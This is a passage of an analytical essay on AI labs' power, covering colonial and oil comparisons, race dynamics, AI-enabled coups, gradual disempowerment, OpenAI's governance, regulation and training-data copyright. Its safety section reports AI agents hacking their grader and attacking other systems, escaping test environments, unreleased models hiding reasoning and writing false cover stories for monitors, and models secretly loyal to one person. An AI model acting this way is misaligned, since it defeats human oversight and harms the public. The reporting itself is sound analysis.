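Hao, Couldry and Mejias could accept all of these results. A better treatment plan for a patient in Nairobi does not help Mophat Okinyi, who had to read thousands of disturbing texts for OpenAI's filter. Colonial governments also promised benefits, and some of their railways and vaccines did help people. The Kenyan trial differs from a civilising mission because researchers based in the country tested the promised benefits and published disappointing results. Patients could also refuse to take part, and 322 did.

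Penda's case also shows that a foreign product can be useful without creating much dependence. Korom and colleagues designed the tool to work with any general model, so Penda could replace OpenAI's model if the price rose. A ministry that got its data centre, chatbot and staff training from one company would find switching much harder.

### Oil and the power to bargain

Yew and colleagues compare these national deals with the agreements that British and American companies made with oil-producing countries in the Middle East. In the first half of the twentieth century, the companies obtained concessions that gave them exclusive rights to land, and they spoke of partnership and modernisation. Aramco, then an American company, presented itself as helping to build the Saudi nation, a story that was also useful to the monarchy. When disputes over labour and profits broke out in Iran, the British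 company that later became BP responded with technical formulas for calculating royalties. These formulas allowed compromise over money but kept the question of who should control the oil out of the negotiations.

The researchers see something similar in the "sovereign" cloud services that American companies now sell in Europe. The provider promises to keep data in Europe, but it can still cut off the service, and US law may still require it to hand data over. A customer can get everything the contract promises and still have much less control than the word "sovereign" suggests.

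Oil-producing countries later won better contracts and then nationalised their industries, but many still depended on foreign expertise. Their workers had learned to operate a supplier's machines, while most engineering and research took place elsewhere. Yew and colleagues worry that training in AI will have the same result, because people may learn one company's tools and little else. They suggest measuring how much technology a deal transfers. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, scores its suppliers on how many Saudis they train, what they pay Saudi employees and how much research they do in the country. By that standard, a course on using ChatGPT would count for less than one that taught Chilean engineers to adapt and run models from any supplier.

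Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits, including one that matters greatly for bargaining. Oil companies needed the host country's oil, whereas OpenAI comes mainly to sell. A government can refuse to buy from OpenAI or deny it public data, land or electricity, but OpenAI can often find customers and resources elsewhere.

The economist Raymond Vernon explained in the 1970s why host countries tended to gain bargaining power over foreign companies with time. Before a company invests, it can threaten to go to another country. Once it has paid for wells and pipelines, it can't take them away, and the government can demand better terms. Data centres probably give a host country less bargaining power. Their chips lose much of their value within a few years, and a government that seized one would not have OpenAI's models.

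Some hosts are still in a strong bargaining position. The United Arab Emirates has money and energy that AI companies want. The Norwegian site had hydropower and soon found another tenant. Poorer countries could coordinate their policies, as oil producers did in 1973. Singapore and Rwanda have already written a guide to AI for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries. A credible alternative also strengthens a government's position, so models that anyone can download are useful even to a government that ends up choosing OpenAI. For Chile, the best time to bargain is probably before it signs the contracts that will determine how its data is used, while its civil servants can still work without the product.

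## The safety case against unaccountable lab power

Chile can refuse to use ChatGPT, but it has no say in which models OpenAI trains next, how fast it trains them, or what its staff do with them before anyone outside the company hears of them. AI safety researchers worry about these decisions. Much of their work concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and some think a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause human extinction. Better training might solve that problem, but a model that obeys its owner perfectly would still give the owner a great deal of power.

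Some lab leaders say this themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the AI he expects as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a vast number of copies of one model that can work separately or together. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the passage in which he ranks AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments. The companies control the data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people. He writes that a company could use its products to "brainwash" those people. He also said in an interview, reported by Fortune (2026), that power was concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident". By June he was using Hao's comparison, naming the East India Company in *Policy on the AI Exponential* as a firm that took on some features of a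 state. In the same essay, he doubts that anyone can safely entrust powerful AI entirely to either companies or governments.

Such warnings also make Anthropic look like the responsible supplier, but most of the arguments behind them come from people who do not run a lab.

### Why labs hurry

Suppose a lab finds that its new model sometimes deceives its testers, and that a fix would take three months. If a rival is two months behind, delaying the release means losing customers and perhaps the lead. The staff can also tell themselves that the rival would be less careful.

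Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put this reasoning into a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Teams also differ in enmity, *e*, which measures how much they mind losing. At *e* = 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than disaster. If all the teams can see each other's capabilities, a leader who is ahead by Δ can raise *s* only to Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, before the second team has reason to cut corners and overtake. With a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster at full enmity and a 60 per cent chance at half that enmity.

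The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out customers, courts and regulators who might punish an accident. It is still useful because it shows how a race can become dangerous even if no team is reckless by temperament. Surprisingly, knowing more about rivals' capabilities can make the race in the model more dangerous, since a team that is just behind knows how much safety to give up.

Amodei's answer to the race is what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices force others to copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic policy persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in the policy. This probably works for policies that require little sacrifice, but a three-month delay requires a lot. Amodei also concedes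 a tension in the strategy, which works best for the leading company even though a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, therefore calls for companies to coordinate, and he thinks some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent much of that time on safety tests, which is a good reason to wait, but for those seven months almost nobody outside the company and its partners knew what the model could do.

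Such a gap matters more when a model can do AI research. If a lab's unreleased model doubled the speed of its research while rivals had nothing similar, a three-month lead would grow to six months after one more quarter, and the next model would come even sooner. Amodei wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thinks this process could move too fast for anyone to understand and control the results.

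The supply of chips and electricity limits how far one lab can get ahead of the others, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have strong unreleased models, so neither has had a monopoly on them. Even so, a government that first learns about a model on the day of its release may be learning about a danger that already existed a year earlier.

An unreleased model can also do damage from inside a lab. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models. According to Amodei, the agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program grading them. The economic damage was minimal and nobody was hurt. Amodei fears that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. That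 is one executive's forecast, but the incident itself shows that rules that apply only once a model is released can come too late.

### When a leader no longer needs people to obey

People who seize power illegally need many others to cooperate. The hardliners' coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what happens once AI can do the work of the people a coup depends on.

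A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow his orders. If the army's drones obey the commander-in-chief and have no instructions about unlawful orders, nobody is left to refuse them. He could do this openly, citing efficiency or a foreign threat.

A lab leader has no army, so Davidson and colleagues think the route would be less direct. Someone at the lab could train a model to behave normally in every test while secretly serving one person. Today, engineers might notice this, and one of them might tell others. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people need to know, and models with this loyalty could pass it on when they train their successors. The government would then buy the models for its forces, and the person they secretly served could use them against the government.

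A small group could also gain power through exclusive access to the strongest models. If only a few executives could use a model much better than any public one at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, they could plan against opponents who had nothing comparable. This risk makes the labs' secrecy about their strongest models a political problem as well as a commercial one.

The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the possibility of refusal. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models that will not help anyone, including the developer's own executives, seize power. They also want outsiders to audit models for hidden loyalties and several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems. Amodei proposes similar safeguards for governments. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, possibly with an "off switch" controlled by judges,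 and he thinks the state should not use these weapons domestically. He would also give anyone facing legal action by the government access to AI at least as good as the government's.

The step from a clever model to physical control is the least certain part of the argument. A lab leader who tried to take power would face a state that has police and soldiers and can cut off a data centre's electricity. No army is automated enough for the full scenario, and rivals with similar models might detect the plot. But the point about refusal still holds at a much smaller scale. A company that wants to do something dubious needs fewer willing engineers than it did five years ago, and using a model in their place removes people who might have refused for the sake of their professional reputation or told a journalist.

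### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that doesn't require anyone to plot. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but mostly because these institutions can't run without people. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of that output. States built schools partly because they needed skilled workers and capable soldiers.

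If AI did most of the work, those pressures would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can ignore them, as long as it keeps the elite and the army content. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might become similar, and with an automated police force it would have less to fear from a revolt.

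They expect competition to drive this. A firm that insists on human oversight of every decision loses to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Families and employers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary. Companies that grow rich through automation can use the money to influence politics and public opinion in its favour.

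People might remain well off for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues call this milder outcome relative disempowerment and compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the surrounding states. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many can no longer afford the basics. The researchers admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

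*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The comparison with oil states also has an exception in Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and still is one. Rich countries already support millions of pensioners who do no paid work, but most workers expect to become pensioners themselves, and AI companies would have no similar reason to support the unemployed. Norway suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of their economic basis if they are established beforehand. Voters would then have good reason to settle who taxes and controls AI while employers and armies still need them.

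Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is hard to test because no society has ever run without human labour. Lab executives are also less to blame in their argument than in the coup scenarios. A well-governed lab that sold its models to every employer in the world would still contribute to the problem, so better executives or a better board would not solve it.

### What insiders said in 2026

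In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the argument about competition in public (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Their statement, which later had 1,171 signatures, was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to slow everyone down together do not exist. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

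That is a cautious request, since the signatories did not ask anyone to stop, or even to slow down yet. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, so the letter was hardly a protest against management. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the US government. The letter is useful mostly because people who run these companies' research admitted that their employers could not be relied on to act alone, however good their intentions.

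In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon went further and resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026). Public attention to the risk surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had similar fears but stayed. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, while judging current models to be low-risk. Those who stay argue that careful people should work at the labs, which is reasonable as long as those people can change what the labs do.

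Two months later, employees also doubted whether some models should ever be released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and that these were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Several sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

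An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. As Mills quotes them, neither spokesperson disputed that the unreleased models are much stronger. Part of the claim is easy to confirm, since an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The account of how badly the models behave relies on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

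Many people suspect, as Hao once did, that all such warnings are advertising. In *More and more, and everyone loses* (2026), Megan Wachspress describes raising this with three protesters from the group Stop AI outside a courthouse in Oakland. When one said that AI would cause human extinction, she asked whether the companies didn't want people to believe that. One protester agreed that it was a marketing ploy. The others were untroubled, and the conversation moved on to water, energy and copyright. The suspicion has some force against executives who talk of godlike machines while raising money, but it explains very little about an employee who resigns, or one who holds shares in the company and says it should stop training models.

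### How OpenAI's board lost to its staff

*Musk v. Altman*, the case that had brought Wachspress to the courthouse, concerned the arrangement meant to keep OpenAI accountable. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit so that nobody would have a financial reason to put speed or profit before the public. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, capped the first investors' return at 100 times their investment, and left the non-profit's board in charge. Microsoft invested a billion dollars that year and much more later. The directors had a duty to the mission and no obligation to maximise anyone's profit.

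On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave almost no details. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed the employees' letter. Five days after the dismissal, the company announced Altman's return, and most of the directors who had opposed him left the board. A law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

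The directors had the formal authority to act, but they had no other source of money or computing power and could not run a laboratory without its researchers. They also explained themselves badly, and a board with a clear public case might have done better. The episode is awkward for both sides of the argument about accountability, because employees overruled the board by using the power to refuse that is meant to restrain a dangerous leader, and they used it to bring the leader back. If AI comes to do most of a lab's research, a future board may be able to dismiss a chief executive more easily, but employees will also have less power to stop a chief executive themselves.

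In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would have given up control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. It completed a different restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also weigh a stated public mission, and no longer capped investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. The attorneys general also required the directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions on safety and security.

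These are real powers, and the attorneys general showed that a state official can change a lab's plans. But almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they were mostly supervising themselves. The safety committee has strong powers, as the directors did in 2023, but no one has tested whether it would use them to stop a model worth billions of dollars.

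Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI, asked a court to undo OpenAI's restructuring. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity he had helped fund into a business that enriched them. At trial in the spring of 2026, the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The restructuring stood, and the court never decided whether the founders had betrayed the charity. Wachspress reports that the organisers of the protests had adopted the slogan "Both sides suck". The three protesters hoped both men would lose, and she thinks both more or less did. The case was a poor test of whether courts can supervise a lab, because it depended on a very rich plaintiff with a grudge and was decided on a filing deadline.

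Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Amodei thinks the industry should go further than such structures. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose two founders hold a majority of the votes.

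### What governments can do

The European Union has the widest formal powers over labs. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks, after both had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

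Those investigations may show how far the powers reach. The AI Act exempts research and testing that a company does before putting a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests in question. If they are right, Europe's regulator has strong powers over a model once it is on the market but weak powers a few months earlier, when the model may be more dangerous.

The United States, where most frontier developers are based, has less AI legislation. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, which Anthropic supported. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the risks they find in using their models internally. It also protects whistleblowers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation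 as largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and want to act. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress or in draft at the start of December. Each would leave stronger state laws in place and create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties without being instructed to, and let the government limit how fast capabilities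 grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Requiring approval before release would do little about a model that a lab intends to keep for itself, so the evaluators best address what insiders fear.

Amodei also favours giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some from outside the company. His plan for legislation adds risk assessments, testing, audits, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier overall. It does not include a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. In June he compared the regulatory powers he wants to those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Terry writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. It is reasonable to distrust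 a company that drafts its own regulations, especially when it can afford compliance better than a start-up can. Legislators should therefore write the rules themselves, and the proposals in Congress suggest that some are trying.

Most other governments have very little influence over the labs. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that American and Chinese companies set the standards in practice, while the United States and the European Union lead in writing the rules. The "Global Majority" largely overlaps with the Global South. The African Union's continental AI strategy, adopted in July 2024, covers subjects that European law treats lightly, such as water use and the loss of local knowledge, but it is not binding. A year later, about 13 African countries had a national strategy or a draft policy. Nigeria and Kenya had bills before their parliaments,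 but Okolo and Raji found that Nigeria's main bill lacked the technical detail to govern how developers build AI systems.

Even a well-drafted Nigerian law would mostly govern how people use AI in Nigeria. The EU can make demands of a Californian lab because the lab would not want to lose access to the European market, and few other governments have that advantage. Governments can also give up checks they already have, as Chile did when it exempted data centres from environmental review.

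The table sets out what each group can do about a lab's decisions as of December 2026.

| Group | Can it get information? | Can it refuse? | Can it win redress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Yes on finances, less on safety. Listed companies such as Anthropic must publish more | They can sell. At OpenAI the foundation chooses the directors | They can sue directors. Under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue a public benefit corporation over its mission |
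| US federal and state governments | Partly, through state transparency laws and tests that companies agree to | They can decline to buy, but have no general power to block a release | Attorneys general can enforce charity and consumer law |
| Foreign governments | The EU can inspect models. Most others depend on what companies publish | The EU can restrict market access. Others can deny contracts, land or power | The EU can impose fines. Few others have the staff or market size to enforce a ruling |
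| Data workers | Usually only the task instructions, sometimes without the client's name | They can quit and lose the income | Mostly against the outsourcing firm that hired them |
| People whose data developers use | General summaries in the EU, but seldom whether a particular work is in the training set | Some developers offer opt-outs, mainly for future training | Through copyright or privacy claims, usually after training has finished |

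Redress is much less useful after a catastrophe than in a dispute over wages or copyright. No court could compensate anyone after a successful coup, so anyone trying to prevent one needs both information and the power to refuse while the lab is still training the model. The outside evaluators at Anthropic come closest to having the information. Amodei says their job is to verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess models. His description doesn't include stopping a training run.

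## Was training data taken or fairly used?

Writers, musicians and photographers often learn that a developer trained a model on their work only after the training is finished, if they learn of it at all. Many say that developers "took" the work, a word that covers three complaints: nobody asked them, nobody paid them, and they had no effective way to refuse. Being asked is different from being able to refuse. A newspaper can refuse by blocking a developer's crawler, for example, even if the developer never asked for permission.

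### How a developer builds a training set

Most of the text comes from crawling. A crawler is a program that downloads a web page, follows the links on it and repeats the process. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of pages, and also run their own crawlers. A site's owner can refuse permission by listing unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt. OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023, eight months after it released ChatGPT. The file is only a request, which a crawler's operator can ignore, and only the site's owner can edit it. A photographer whose picture appears on a magazine's website and a novelist whose book has been pirated have no say in what it lists.

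Software then filters the pages, because much of the web is menus, spam and error messages, and this filtering also determines whose writing is used for training. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reports that filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 per cent. OpenAI trained the filter to recognise good text partly by using pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 93 per cent of the words in the final training set were English.

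The next step removes duplicates. A program breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words, turns these into a compact fingerprint, and discards documents whose fingerprints nearly match. Removing duplicates saves computation and makes the model less likely to memorise a passage. It works less well for text such as a famous song lyric, which may appear on hundreds of otherwise different pages.

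Finally, developers add material they have licensed or bought, such as news archives and books. This is usually the stage at which they pay for data, though the money may not reach the author. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, but any copies it bought second-hand earned their authors nothing. Paying for the crawled pages would be harder because each comes with a web address but seldom with the name of the rights holder.

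### The case for fair use

American law allows copying without permission if the use is fair. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Developers rely mainly on purpose and market effect.

The US Justice Department supported the developers' fair use argument in a filing on 1 September 2026 in the copyright cases against OpenAI. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, by the law professor Matthew Sag, explains the filing and agrees with most of it. An author writes to inform or entertain readers, while a developer copies the text so that a model can learn statistical patterns in vocabulary, syntax and knowledge. Courts have accepted similar copying by search engines, plagiarism detectors and engineers who take software apart to see how it works. In those cases a machine had to copy protected material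 but did not ordinarily pass the author's expression on to the public. If a model reproduces a protected passage, a court can deal with that output separately.

On market effect, the department argues that copyright protects authors against copies of their work but not against competition. A chatbot that helps someone write a different thriller may draw some readers away from existing thriller writers, as another human author would. The department therefore rejects "market dilution", the theory that large numbers of machine-written books count as harm even if none of them copies anything.

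Sag adds that licensing cannot work at this scale. Collecting societies manage millions of rights, but he thinks training a frontier model would involve billions. He also thinks the licensing deals in the news cover a tiny fraction of the data. The U.S. Department of Justice made an argument from national interest, telling the court that paid licensing would put American companies "at a competitive disadvantage", as Albanese (2026) reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*.

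Rights holders dispute nearly all of this. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents them, argued in a brief to the same court that training is not a transformative purpose, that licensing markets already exist, and that knowingly using pirated copies should count heavily against a developer. It also relies on a 2023 Supreme Court decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which made it harder to defend a copy by pointing to a new meaning or message. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) describes another brief, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh, which argues that licences for AI training are workable.

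Sag is probably right that no developer could ask every author for permission. That is a good reason for not asking but a weaker one for not paying, since a government can collect a levy and distribute it without each author's prior agreement. Several European countries have done this for decades with private copying of music. The argument from national interest has even less to do with fairness to authors. Under it, they would bear a cost for the sake of American industry, even if they are foreigners who can't vote in the United States.

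### What the courts have decided

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for developers on training, for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training Claude on books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping more than seven million pirated books in a "central library" was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled against 13 authors largely because they had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought dilution of that market would make training without permission unlawful in many other cases. Sag points out that the decision did not depend on these remarks and that the parties had not argued the point.

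The first appeal ruling on AI training went the other way, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS, a start-up, built a legal search engine using about 25,000 practice memos, whose writers had drawn on thousands of Westlaw's summaries of points of law. In September 2026 the court held that this was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) stresses that ROSS had a very similar purpose to Westlaw and wanted to compete directly with it. The opinion also notes that ROSS's system was not generative, because it only returned passages from existing judicial opinions. The ruling shows that a developer can't defend copying just by calling it training. It helps newspapers more than poets, because a newspaper's readers may ask a chatbot for the news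 instead.

The largest test is before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing the combined cases of the Authors Guild, The New York Times and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial. The publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Meanwhile, other copyright owners filed eight new AI suits in November 2026, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

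European law instead allows developers to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on the scope of this exception in a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, the German music collecting society, over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), OpenAI argued that its models hold patterns learned from the whole dataset and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce.

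The court disagreed because simple prompts reproduced large parts of the lyrics. It held that the exception covered building the dataset but not training that left the lyrics memorised in the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). It also found that authors had not implicitly consented, since AI training is not an expected use of a song (Bird & Bird, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*). OpenAI has appealed.

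If the ruling stands, it will mostly help people whose work is famous enough for a model to memorise. A blogger whose post appeared once in the training set could rarely get the model to reproduce it. GEMA wants payment. It has offered AI companies a licence since September 2024 and complains that OpenAI pays its members nothing.

In 2026 the same court went further in a case against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. The court applied American fair use law to copying done in the United States and found infringement, partly because Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). A Munich court can thus rule on training done in the United States, at least when the developer also offers its product in Germany.

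### Three thousand dollars a book

Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion before a jury could decide what it owed for the pirated library. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), an average of about $3,100 a book. The authors' lawyers received about $101 million, which leaves roughly $2,900 a book. Many authors split the money with their publishers.

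American law normally sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work if the owner registered it in time. The settlement pays about four times the minimum, or 2 per cent of the maximum. Some authors called it too small, but the judge replied that they had not realistically assessed the risks of a trial, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). An Anthropic lawyer said that more than 91 per cent of the authors and publishers covered had claimed their share. Claiming a share is good evidence that they wanted the money, but it does not mean they accept the use of their work for training.

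Anthropic's settlement compensates authors for piracy. Under Alsup's ruling, the company could have bought a second-hand copy of each book, scanned it, trained on it, and owed the author nothing. At, say, $15 a copy, all 482,000 books would have cost about $7 million. So the settlement answers the complaint about payment only because Anthropic happened to pirate the books, and it does nothing for an author who wanted to keep her novel out of Claude.

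The settlement also left out most of the world's authors. A book qualified only if its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. This condition follows from the rule on damages. Most countries don't require registration, and the Berne Convention, the international copyright treaty, forbids making a foreign author's copyright depend on it. Foreign authors can therefore own a valid American copyright and still be unable to claim the damages that made Anthropic settle. A Kenyan novelist whose publisher never brought out an American edition probably didn't register. If her book was in the library, she could still sue, but she would have to prove her actual loss and pay her own lawyer.

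Some objectors complained that the settlement wrongly excluded copyright owners, but the judge overruled them. The seven million files included many duplicates, so the difference between seven million and 482,000 is not a count of cheated authors.

### Payment without permission

In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed. Authors could not refuse, but developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to creators. A government-appointed committee would set the rate. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked instead for a copyright exception that authors could opt out of.

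The plan deals with Sag's problem of scale, because a developer would need only one licence. It also would not require an Indian author to register anything in Washington. But the payments could be very small. If developers paid 1 per cent of $10 billion in revenue, and the body divided the money equally among ten million works, each work would earn $10 a year. Couldry and Mejias, who oppose paying people for data, would presumably object to the plan even at a higher rate.

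| Source of the data | Does anyone ask the creator? | Who receives money? | Can the creator refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling, if US courts find it fair | No | Nobody | Only by blocking crawlers, if she runs the site |
| Crawling under the EU's text-mining exception | No | Nobody | Yes, with a machine-readable notice |
| Buying and scanning printed books | No | The seller, and the author if the copy is new | No |
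| A licence from a publisher | Depends on her contract | The publisher, and often the author | Depends on her contract |
| India's proposed licence | No | Creators, through a central body | No |

### Whose language is it?

All these rules treat a work as belonging to an author or a company. Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, raises a complaint that does not fit them. It has decades of recordings in the Māori language, te reo Māori, including some of elders who grew up before English had changed how people spoke the language. It built a speech recognition tool to make the archive searchable. In 2018 it asked people to read phrases aloud, and within ten days it had more than 300 hours of labelled speech.

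*Data Rich* (Hao, 2026) describes how Te Hiku kept asking its community whether people wanted the tool, and promised never to give the data to large technology companies. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and its licence allows only uses that benefit Māori. It kept control of the data while using foreign technology, Nvidia's chips and software, to train its models.

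In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Te Hiku's staff noticed that OpenAI's paper listed 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian. In a post that called Whisper another case study in colonisation, they asked where the audio had come from and who had given OpenAI the right to use it. The Māori figure may be too high, since OpenAI reported in the same paper that most of its supposed Welsh translation data was English speech that software had mislabelled. Te Hiku had no way to check the figure, which was part of its complaint.

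A company that pays for recordings can build a usable model of a language even if other speakers object, because it needs only a few hundred willing ones. The American company Lionbridge offered Māori speakers money for recordings. In India, the non-profit Karya pays people to read aloud in languages such as Kannada and promises them more if it resells the recordings. Te Hiku opposed Lionbridge's offer for a similar reason. Its leaders, Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, say that colonisers took Māori land and tried to sell it back, and that companies now want to do the same with data.

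Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin researcher, told Axios in *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* that American companies racing against China see talks with Indigenous communities as slow and expensive. He added that some traditional knowledge is deliberately kept private. More data and better accuracy would make the exposure of that knowledge worse.

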